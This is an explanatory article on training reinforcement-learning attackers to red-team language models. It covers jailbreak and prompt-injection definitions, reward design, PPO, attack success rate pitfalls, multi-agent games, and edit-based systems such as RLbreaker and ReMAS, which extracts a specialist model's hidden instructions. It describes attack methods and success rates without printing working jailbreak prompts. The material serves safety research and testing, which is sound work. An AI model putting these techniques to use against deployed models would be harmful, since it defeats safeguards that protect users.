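# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for automated red-teaming of language models

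## What is red-teaming by reinforcement learning?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before others exploit them. In a language model, the fault is usually a reply the developer never wants it to give, such as an insult, a stranger's phone number or instructions for a crime. At first, people wrote most of the tests by hand. This was expensive and covered only what the testers thought of, so researchers began using programs to search for faults. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward, is one way to train such a program.

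Most of the attacks in this field are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its safety training would normally make it refuse. A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in material that the model handles for an innocent user, such as a web page or tool output. An injection can aim at any behaviour the user did not ask for, even answering in the wrong language. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single test for unsafe text can therefore detect every success, so they generate a separate yes-or-no criterion for each goal. Defences against injection have since improved a good deal. By mid-2026 Anthropic reported no successful injections against its Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according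 to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### The attack loop

In automated red-teaming, an attacker writes a prompt, the target model replies, a judge scores the reply, and a learning algorithm uses that score as a reward to adjust the attacker. This loop then repeats. *Active Attacks* (2025) describes the basic version, in which the target stays fixed and the judge is a toxicity classifier. In the notation of Beutel and colleagues, the target $M$ turns a prompt $p$ into a response $y = M(p)$, and the judge $R$ gives the response a numerical score. Training searches for the attacker whose prompts earn the highest average score.

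Reinforcement learning needs only the judge's score to search for attacks, though it takes many queries. An attacker with full access to the target could search more directly by using the gradient, which measures how a small change to the input would shift the output. But text consists of separate words, so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and most targets sit behind an interface that returns only text. The judge may have no gradient either. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a few lines of code that check a reply for a social security number. The paper assumes neither a differentiable judge nor access to the target's inner workings.

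### One episode, step by step

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. In red-teaming, the agent is the attacker, and the environment is everything that responds to it, mainly the target and the judge. The *state* is the full set of facts that determine what can happen next. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives. An *action* is one choice by the agent, and the *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. An *episode* runs from a fresh start to a stopping point.

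Designers choose what counts as one action. For Perez and colleagues, the attacker is a language model that writes a question, and each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) treats an attack as a conversation, and one action is a whole message plus the reasoning before it. The episode ends when the target fails or the conversation reaches its turn limit. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller attacker, a two-layer network that picks an edit, such as shortening or rephrasing, from a short list. A helper model then applies the edit to the prompt.

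Take an attacker of this last kind and an episode of three steps, with invented rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker first chooses to rephrase the prompt, and the judge scores the target's reply at 0.2. It then shortens the prompt, and the score falls to 0.1. Finally it expands the prompt, and the score jumps to 0.8. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

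$$G = 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.9^2 \times 0.8 = 0.2 + 0.09 + 0.648 = 0.938.$$

The second step shows why the algorithm works with returns. Shortening earned the lowest immediate reward of the three, but the return from that step onward is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$ because a strong result followed. We can't tell from one episode whether the shortening helped or merely came before the success. Working this out over many episodes is the *credit assignment* problem, and it gets harder as episodes grow longer. Longer episodes also leave more room to search, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that this trade-off depends on the target. Their attacker did better with long episodes of up to 50 steps against two small Llama 3.2 models, but with only 5 steps against Qwen3-4B.

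The rewards in the example are *dense* because every step earns a graded score. A *sparse* reward is 1 when the score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.7, the same episode would earn 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81, and an episode that peaked at 0.6 would give the attacker nothing to learn from. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried both kinds of reward, scoring each of the target's replies by its cosine similarity to a reference answer, which measures how closely two texts match after an encoder turns each into a list of numbers. Against Qwen3-4B, the sparse reward was clearly better, with a success rate of 63.1% against 46.4%. The dense reward did better on the Llama models, but only by about four percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlap. They suggest that when a target refuses often, the attacker succeeds too rarely to learn from a sparse reward, while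 on an easier target a dense reward can steer the attacker toward replies that resemble success but fall short of it. When they made success rarer by placing separate safeguard models around the targets, the dense reward did better in every pairing, which fits this explanation.

### What the attacker cannot see

Mohammedalamen and colleagues model the attack as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard description of a problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The hidden state includes the target's parameters and configuration, and the attacker receives text or a numerical encoding of text.

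Situations that look identical to the attacker can call for different actions. Suppose two copies of a target carry different hidden instructions from their operators, and both refuse the opening prompt in the same words. Rephrasing might then succeed against one copy and fail against the other, and the attacker cannot tell from the refusal which copy it faces. Earlier prompts and replies provide some evidence, so in theory the best policy uses the whole history. Practical attackers often use less information. For example, Mohammedalamen and colleagues specify an observation that contains an encoding of the current prompt template, the step number, a flag for the end of the episode and the previous action. An attacker with that observation learns about the target's replies only through the reward.

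### Actors and critics

A *value function* $V(s)$ estimates the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows its current policy. If the state is hidden, the function uses the observation instead. The *advantage* of an action, written $\hat{A}$, is the return that followed it minus the return that the value function predicted. If the value function had predicted 0.7 at the start of the example episode, the return of 0.938 would give the opening choice an advantage of 0.238. The episode went better than predicted, so the attacker should make that choice a little more often.

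A *policy gradient* method turns this idea into an update rule. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the estimate:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ sets the size of the move and reverses it when the action turned out worse than expected. Summing and dividing by $N$ averages over a batch of $N$ recorded steps. The gradient runs only through the attacker's network. The target and the judge enter the formula as numbers inside $\hat{A}_t$, so the method works without access to the target's internals.

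An *actor-critic* method trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the value function. The critic learns by minimizing the squared error between its predictions and the returns that follow. Without a critic, an attacker whose rewards are all positive would raise the probability of every action it tried, and only averaging over many episodes would separate the good actions from the bad. The critic's predictions serve as a baseline that removes much of the noise from these updates. The critic doesn't choose actions, so a trained attacker can run without it.

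Methods also differ in which data they can learn from. An *on-policy* method learns from steps that the current policy has just taken and then discards them. An *off-policy* method can also learn from steps taken by older versions of the policy, which it stores in a replay buffer. Reusing steps is attractive for red-teaming because every step requires at least one call to the target and often further calls to a helper model and a judge. Even so, most work has used on-policy methods. Mohammedalamen and colleagues believe they were the first to apply value-based deep reinforcement learning to this task. They used a double deep Q-network, an off-policy method that estimates the value of each available action and favors the action with the highest estimate. It performed about as well as the standard on-policy method on their four targets, all small open-weight models.

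### From the first learned attackers to PPO

Perez and colleagues trained one of the first attackers of this kind in 2022. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was a second copy of Gopher that wrote opening questions. The judge was a smaller classifier that estimated the probability $r$ that the chatbot's reply was offensive. The reward was $-\log(1-r)$, which rises steeply as $r$ approaches 1, from about 0.7 at $r = 0.5$ to 4.6 at $r = 0.99$. A question without a question mark received a reward of $-3$ instead.

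Perez and colleagues first trained the attacker by ordinary fine-tuning on questions that had already drawn offensive replies. They then trained it with an actor-critic method called A2C, whose critic predicted the final reward at every token, with no discount. To keep the attacker from settling on a single successful question, they added a KL penalty, which penalized it for drifting from the word probabilities it had started with. They varied the weight of this penalty and measured the variety of the questions by Self-BLEU, a score of how much the questions resemble one another.

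| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher means more alike) |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher with a simple prompt, no training | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 |

With the strongest penalty, the attacker roughly matched the human testers on both measures. With the weakest, it drew more than eleven times as many offensive replies as the untrained model, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". This repetition of one successful theme is called mode collapse. It follows from the objective, because an attacker that maximises expected reward gains nothing from finding a second weakness once the first one works. Beutel and colleagues still listed mode collapse as a central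 problem of the field in 2024, and responded by rewarding their attacker for differing from its earlier attempts.

Researchers soon replaced A2C with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues had introduced in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO is also an actor-critic method. Its purpose is to get more learning out of each batch of data without wrecking the policy. A plain policy gradient is valid for one small update. Repeated updates on the same batch tend to push the policy much too far, because the data describe a policy that no longer exists. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability when the agent collected the batch, and maximises

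$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the attacker chose "rephrase" with probability 0.20 and the advantage was positive. The objective improves as that probability rises to 0.24, where the ratio reaches 1.2, and beyond that point there is nothing more to gain. For an action with a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.16. Taking the minimum means that the clip never hides a change for the worse. After several passes over the batch, PPO discards it and collects another, so it remains an on-policy method. The clip matters a great deal in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or penalty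 at all.

PPO still needs a good starting point. *No Offense Taken* (2023), a small-scale follow-up to the Gopher work, used PPO to train attackers based on GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model than Gopher. PPO raised the rate at which one attacker drew offensive replies from 42% to 69%, but raised another's only from 3.7% to 4.2%. An attacker that almost never succeeds gives PPO few successes to reinforce, which is the sparse-reward problem again.

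According to Mohammedalamen and colleagues, most later work that fine-tunes a language model as the attacker has used PPO. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has recently become more common. It samples a group of outputs for the same task and compares each one's reward with the group's average, which removes the need for a critic. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) is among the recent papers that apply GRPO to red-teaming.

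### Attack success rate

A red team that only wants to prove a fault exists needs a single example. Comparing two attackers, or two targets, takes a measure, and the usual one is the attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of test goals on which the judge records a failure within a stated number of tries. For $n$ goals, a judge $J$ and at most $K$ tries per goal,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{\text{number of goals with at least one reply that } J \text{ counts as a failure}}{n}.$$

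Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because the rate measures the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed. If each of 50 goals is tried 20 times, and 10 goals have one success each while the rest have none, the ASR is 20%, although only 10 of the 1,000 attacks worked.

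More tries raise the measured success rate even when the attack gets no better. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$, that is 1% with one try, about 60% with 90 and 98% with 392. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper in which one method had scored 89% and another 31% against Llama 2 13B. The first method had drawn 392 replies for each goal, and the second only one. They also sent unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high, and at least one reply counted as a safety failure for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, under a similar but not identical judge. These target models are old, but a learned attacker still has to beat simple repetition with the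 same number of tries.

The independence formula is a rough guide. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), on Schneier on Security, reproduces July 2026 results for injection attacks on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, whereas the formula would predict about 38%. Goals of unequal difficulty would produce such a gap, since extra tries add little on a goal that is nearly hopeless or already achieved. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a goal only if all $k$ tries succeed, so its rate falls as $k$ grows and measures how dependable an attack is.

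The choice of judge can change the attack success rate (ASR) just as much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, on three small open-weight models. The ASR was 96.0% with a judge that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model judge that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers then read the final replies from one of the targets and found that in 31 of 50 cases the model had only translated the request back into English.

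## Who are the agents, and when does it matter that there are several?

A red-teaming system usually contains several language models but often only one agent in the reinforcement learning sense. In the attacker built by Mohammedalamen and colleagues, for example, only the small network that picks the edits learns. The helper model, the target and the judge don't change, so they can serve as a fixed environment for that network. The problem becomes multi-agent when a second policy learns at the same time.

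### Markov games

The usual model for several learners in one environment is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) applied it to learning agents. Littman observed that in the single-agent framework, any other agent can only be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

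*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines a Markov game by five elements, $(N, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{R_i\})$. There are $N$ agents and a set of states $S$, and agent $i$ chooses from its own set of actions $A_i$. The agents' actions at one step form the joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N, s')$ is the reward of agent $i$. Both functions take the joint action as input, so the value of one agent's edit depends on the other agents' edits.

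The rewards determine the kind of game. Agents with identical rewards form a team, and agents with opposite rewards are opponents. In the standard form, all agents act simultaneously. This doesn't quite fit an attack, because the target receives the prompt before it replies. *MAGIC* (2026) therefore models the attacker and defender as moving in sequence.

### Teammates, opponents and populations

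In the cooperative arrangement, several agents work on one prompt and share one reward. PathSeeker, an attack system with two agents, works this way. The earlier *MultiPrompter* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2023) trained a team of small language models to improve prompts for an image generator. Each agent writes one part of the prompt and decides when to hand over to the next, and the team is rewarded for the relevance and beauty of the resulting image. The team's average test reward was 0.76, against 0.28 for a single agent trained with PPO. This gap doesn't measure the effect of extra agents alone, because the team also had a centralised critic, which takes other agents' actions into account during training.

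Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to the smaller search that each agent faces. With a vocabulary of 10 words and a prompt of six, a single agent searches among $10^6$ prompts. If two agents write half the prompt each, every agent searches among only $10^3$ three-word sequences. But there are still $10^6$ possible prompts, and the best second half depends on the first. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* points out that dividing a fixed set of choices among more agents leaves the number of joint actions unchanged and adds the difficulty of coordinating the agents. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, in which every team they tried beat the single agent, but performance peaked at three agents and then declined.

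In the adversarial arrangement, the defender also learns, and is rewarded when the attack fails. A third arrangement trains a population of attackers. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained four attackers and divided 11 attack styles among them. An attacker is rewarded when its prompt matches the requested style and draws a harmful reply in the requested risk category. Every 400 steps, the algorithm reassigns the styles, favouring those that each attacker already produces most. The attackers share a replay buffer, but no attacker's reward depends on what another one writes. Training them between reassignments is therefore close to solving four separate single-agent problems, and the main gain to expect is a division of labour.

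Wang and colleagues report that their method improved coverage of the combinations of style and risk category by 27.63% over earlier methods. Because the method also rewards attackers for matching a requested style, this figure mixes two effects. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, set a population of attackers against a population of defenders and searched for an approximate Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

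### Several models without several learners

Some well-known attack methods resemble multi-agent systems but contain no learning agents. In PAIR, one language model proposes a prompt and revises it using feedback on the result. TAP refines several prompts this way at once and prunes the weak ones. Both improve a prompt within a single attack, but neither updates the attacking model's parameters, so the next attack starts from the same policy.

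In other work, the target is the multi-agent system. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents ReMAS, which targets a system made up of a coordinator model and several specialised models. The coordinator passes each request to one of the specialists, often after rewording it. The attack succeeds if it extracts the hidden instructions of a chosen specialist, which is difficult because the attacker has no direct contact with that specialist.

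ReMAS trains two attacker models. The first learns to write a request that makes the specialist reveal its instructions. The second learns to write a wrapper that gets this request past the coordinator intact, and it receives no reward if the coordinator picks the wrong specialist. Each model has its own reward and training stage, and the target stays fixed in both, so ReMAS solves two single-agent problems in sequence. Its attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 62% to 89% across seven kinds of specialist, compared with 14% to 28% for the strongest of three other methods, which included PAIR and TAP. Jia and colleagues ran these tests on simulated systems built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. During training, the attackers also learned from internal signals that an outsider would not normally see, such as the request the coordinator forwarded.

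### Why the environment moves

When agents learn simultaneously, each agent's environment is *non-stationary*, meaning the same action in the same state can bring different results as training goes on. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that researchers also call this the moving target problem. A small cooperative game shows how it arises. Two agents each choose edit A or edit B, and both receive the reward in the table.

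| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0 | 0.6 |

Suppose agent 2 chooses A half the time. Agent 1 then expects 0.5 from A and 0.3 from B, so it should choose A. If agent 2 later drifts to choosing A only 20% of the time, agent 1 expects 0.2 from A and 0.48 from B, so it should now choose B, even though the target, the judge and the table are the same. If agent 1 had chosen A throughout, its average reward would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) identifies this kind of shift as the reason the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer hold.

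Opponents that learn at the same time may never stop changing their strategies. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses repeated rock-paper-scissors as an example. If one player comes to favour paper, the other learns to favour scissors, which gives the first player a reason to change again. Designers can slow this down by letting only one side learn at a time. *Learning to Attack and Defend* freezes the defender while the attacker trains, then freezes the attacker while the defender trains. The attacker's environment stays fixed while it trains, but the attacker has to adapt to a changed defender in its next training phase.

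### When a team is one agent

Now suppose that two agents edit the same prompt, see the same inputs and receive the same reward. If each chooses without knowing the other's choice, the probability of a joint action is a product:

$$\pi(a_1, a_2 \mid s) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid s).$$

This is called a *factored* policy. A single agent could have the same policy if its network had two outputs, one for each edit. With 10 possible edits for each part, the network produces 20 probabilities, while an unrestricted policy needs 100, one for each pair of edits.

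Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that if every agent sees the full state, single-agent methods can solve the game by treating the joint action as one action. The solution is easy to split up because each agent can work out the joint action from the state and carry out its own part. Attackers never see the full state, but the same reasoning applies to agents that share all their observations and remember the same history.

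The problem is much harder when the agents observe different things. In the worst case, according to Amato, the computation needed to find the best team policy grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, compared with only polynomially when the problem is fully observed. Robots on a team may have to work with different observations, because each has its own sensors and communication can fail. But two agents that edit a prompt usually run in the same program, so the designer can give them the same inputs.

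Training can be equivalent too. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, a paper first presented in 2000, proved that separate agents with a shared reward make exactly the same policy-gradient updates as one learner with a factored policy. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the parameters $\theta_1$ of the first agent appear in only one of its terms:

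$$\nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi(a_1, a_2 \mid s) = \nabla_{\theta_1}\big[\log \pi_1(a_1 \mid s) + \log \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\big] = \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_1(a_1 \mid s).$$

Each agent can therefore ignore the other's parameters and still follow the gradient of the team's reward. Non-stationarity is less of a problem here than the general warnings suggest, provided both agents update simultaneously from the same episodes. The proof covers plain policy gradients, and the equivalence fails for PPO if each agent clips its own probability ratio. If two agents can each raise the probability of their own action by a factor of 1.2, together they can raise the probability of the pair of actions by a factor of 1.44, whereas a single learner that clips the joint ratio would stop at 1.2.

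### What a factored policy loses

In the payoff table, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose A. The expected reward is

$$J(p,q) = pq + 0.6\,(1-p)(1-q).$$

If both agents choose at random with equal probability, each of the four pairs comes up a quarter of the time and the average reward is $0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4$. A policy that uses only the two matching pairs, each half the time, averages $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$. Agents that choose independently can't reproduce this mixture, because once both vary their edits, some attempts combine A with B and receive no reward.

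However, the best average reward comes from playing (A, A) every time, which two independent agents can do. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) proves more generally that letting agents correlate their random choices doesn't raise the best achievable reward, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. The proof assumes that all agents know the joint history.

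*Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cautions that agents may still not find the best pair. Choosing A is better for agent 1 only if $q > 0.6(1-q)$, so agent 2 must choose A more than 37.5% of the time. If both agents start at 30%, the gradient pushes both towards B, and they settle on a reward of 0.6. A learner with a separate probability for each pair would do better from the same start. Its average reward there is 0.384, so (A, A), which has a reward of 1, would become more likely. This failure has the same form as the non-stationarity in the table, since each agent responds correctly to a partner that hasn't yet learned to choose A.

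Being unable to mix pairs matters most when the red team wants varied attacks, because a developer who patches (A, A) still needs to know about (B, B). Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this limit in a game where four agents each choose one of four actions and earn a reward only if all their choices differ. Of the 256 joint actions, 24 succeed. Independent policies always settled on one of them, but a policy in which each agent sees the choices of earlier agents learned to use all 24.

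For two editors, such a policy has the form $\pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid s, a_1)$. The second agent sees the first one's choice and matches it, so the team can mix (A, A) and (B, B) without producing mismatched pairs. Kim and colleagues' agents already work this way, because each sees the text written so far. Fu and colleagues observed that policies of this form learn more slowly, particularly in games with many agents. A shared random number would also work if both agents learned to choose A when it is high and B when it is low. A shared record of past attacks would work too, because the agents could use it to alternate between the two pairs.

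Fu and colleagues also found a problem with giving agents the same network, a common way to save parameters. In the two-agent version of their game, a shared policy that chooses the first action with probability $\alpha$ succeeds with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which never exceeds one half. Two editors with identical inputs and a shared network would similarly struggle to learn that one should shorten the text while the other rephrases it. Adding an identifying label to each agent's input removes the problem.

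Being able to mix pairs doesn't ensure that training will preserve the mixture, because rewarding only success can still lead to mode collapse. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that when a single attacker was trained alongside a defender, the spread of its attacks fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 of its level before training in three runs. To produce varied attacks, a team therefore needs both a policy that can represent them and a reward that favours them.

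### Do edits reinforce each other?

The payoff table assumes that the value of one agent's edit depends strongly on the other's. Switching from B to A gains 1 if the partner has chosen A and loses 0.6 if the partner has chosen B. If the effects of real edits simply added, each agent could look for its own best edit and ignore its partner, and coordination would not be worth learning.

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues tested this directly in *Compositional Jailbreaking* (May 2026). They combined 12 simple edits to harmful requests into all 132 ordered pairs, then applied each pair, one edit after the other, to 520 requests. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. A pair counted as successful if traces of both edits survived in the final prompt and the pair had a higher ASR than either edit alone. They also discarded pairs that preserved both edits in too few prompts.

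Only about 7 to 18 of the 132 pairs (5% to 14%) passed, depending on the target, and no pair improved the ASR consistently on all three targets. Many combinations failed before reaching the target, because the second edit erased the first or the first left text that the second could not use. Order also mattered, and edits that disrupted individual characters were especially destructive when they came first. Pairs could fail even when both edits survived. In one group of pairs, both edits persisted in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts, but the average ASR was only 0.76%.

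Even the small share of successful pairs may be an overestimate. Bugnot and colleagues calculated a pair's ASR only on prompts in which both edits had survived, but compared it with the ASR of each single edit on all 520 prompts. If the surviving prompts were easier, a pair could pass even if its edits did not reinforce each other. Any increase counted as a success, however small, so some pairs may also have passed by chance.

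The study gives good evidence that edits interact, but mostly by interfering with each other. A team still has something to learn, since avoiding bad pairs requires as much coordination as finding good ones. However, the interference also makes a single agent hard to beat. One of the 12 edits, used alone, reached an ASR of 63.1% on DeepSeek's model, 69.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 46.6% on GPT-4 Turbo, while the average edit reached 11.9%, 14.8% and 7.0%. Applying a weaker edit before this strong one worked better than the weaker edit alone but consistently worse than the strong edit alone. A team that must apply two edits at every step could therefore do worse than one agent that applies a single good edit, unless one of the team's members can leave the text unchanged.

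A team of learning agents might find better combinations than these averages suggest. Bugnot and colleagues fixed each sequence in advance and used no feedback from the target, while a trained attacker can choose a different sequence for each request and take more than two steps. Agents that work on separate parts of a prompt would also be less likely to overwrite each other's changes. The researchers deliberately chose older targets that weak attacks could still sometimes break, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to current models.

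## How does editing a prompt become a choice among actions?

An attacker's actions can be as small as a token or as large as a whole message. With small actions, the agent can produce any text, but it has to search an enormous number of possible sequences. Larger actions reduce the search because fixed code or another model does most of the writing.

### Tokens and free text

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, trained an agent to build a prompt one token at a time. They wanted prompts that help a model classify texts or change their style, but an attack has the same form as a learning problem. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a prompt of $T$ positions allow $V^T$ different prompts. With 50,000 tokens and 20 positions, that is

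$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 10^{94}.$$

For classification, Deng and colleagues kept the prompts to two or five tokens, but even five tokens allow about $3 \times 10^{23}$ strings. The agent receives its reward only when the prompt is complete, so it has to learn which tokens contributed to it. The best prompts were often ungrammatical gibberish, although they still worked fairly well on other language models. Gibberish is a drawback for a red team because a filter can reject text to which a language model assigns low probability.

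Free-text attackers also choose tokens, but they start from a model that can already write. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes prompt writing as the same token-by-token process and begins with a model fine-tuned for the task, as Perez and colleagues did with Gopher. Such a model gives most of its probability to readable text, which shrinks the search in practice, although the number of possible strings stays the same.

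A designer can also treat the whole message $y$ as one action, because its log-probability is the sum of those of its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the text that the model starts from. Both descriptions have the same model and the same possible messages. They differ in credit assignment, where training can give the whole message one advantage or give each token its own.

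### Edits from a list

Another approach is to start from a finished prompt and change parts of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TEMPERA*, did this for text classification. Their agent can swap two phrases of an instruction, delete a phrase or add one. For an instruction of $l$ phrases, this gives

$$\frac{l(l-1)}{2} + 2l$$

actions, or 20 for five phrases. The agent can also exchange the worked examples in the prompt and change the words that stand for the classes. Ordinary code carries out each edit, so the same edit to the same prompt always has the same result. The phrase edits added little in these experiments. Removing them lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points on three tasks.

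*When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie et al., 2024) applies a coarser kind of edit to jailbreaking. The agent in its system, RLbreaker, chooses among five actions: rephrase the prompt, shorten it, expand it, write a similar one, or cross it with another prompt. A helper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, does the rewriting. The agent is a small network that outputs a probability for each action. PPO can train this network directly, whereas a method built for continuous actions would need a continuous relaxation of the choice.

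With five actions and at most five steps per episode, there are only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ full-length sequences of actions. A list of 17 actions allows about 1.4 million sequences of that length, and a list of 25 allows about 9.8 million. Two agents that each choose from five actions also have 25 joint actions at each step, although some systems, such as PathSeeker, give each agent its own list.

Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that added tokens to the request one by one. It never succeeded against either target, a small Llama chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is evidence against learning to write from token choices alone, but weak evidence about attackers that start from a capable language model.

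Choosing edits with a learned policy seems to work better than choosing them at random. RLbreaker took its edits from GPTFuzzer, an earlier attack that picks among them randomly. In 2024, with GPT-4 as the judge, RLbreaker had an attack success rate (ASR) of 52.5% on Llama 2 70B, compared with 15.0% for GPTFuzzer. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 36.9% and 10.3%. The two systems also differ in other ways, including how they measure progress during the search.

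*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using a list of 17 edits, ten of which add some form of persuasion. Each attack on the target model, Qwen3-8B, could use up to five edits. Choosing edits at random reached an ASR of 64%, repeating one fixed edit reached 74%, and the trained agent reached 96%.

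However, that agent learned from a reward based on the target's internal attention, which an outsider can't observe. When the reward recorded only success or failure, the agent reached 82%, 8 points more than the fixed edit. A single strong edit was also hard to beat in the experiments by Bugnot and colleagues.

### Combining stored ingredients

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, have the agent choose what goes into an attack instead of how to edit a prompt. The agent selects one request and one or more tactics from an open collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics, and a helper model writes the attack from them. There are about 672 million ways to pair one request with one tactic, and more than 8 trillion combinations with a second tactic.

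Each attack takes a single step, so the agent is a *contextual bandit*, a learner that makes one choice per episode and doesn't need to estimate later rewards. In each trial, the system draws 500 combinations at random and encodes the texts in each as numbers. A network with about 2,200 weights then predicts how well each combination will do. Always taking the highest prediction would neglect combinations about which the network is unsure. The system therefore draws a score for each one from a normal distribution,

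$$\hat{r} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the prediction and $\sigma^2$ is larger when the network has seen little that resembles the combination. The combination with the highest score goes to the helper model, and the judge's verdict updates the network. The system doesn't reuse a combination that has succeeded.

Zymet and colleagues compared this agent with random pairing over 10,000 trials per target. A "subtle" setting favours exploration, and an "aggressive" one favours combinations that resemble past successes. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B. The success rate here is measured over trials, unlike the ASR, which is measured over goals.

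| | Random pairing | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Different requests among the successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity of those requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

The system more than doubled the success rate of random pairing only in its aggressive setting, whose successes were also more alike. The subtle setting raised the rate by 35% to 77%, depending on the target, and found successes for more of the requests. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reported the doubling as a result for the whole system.

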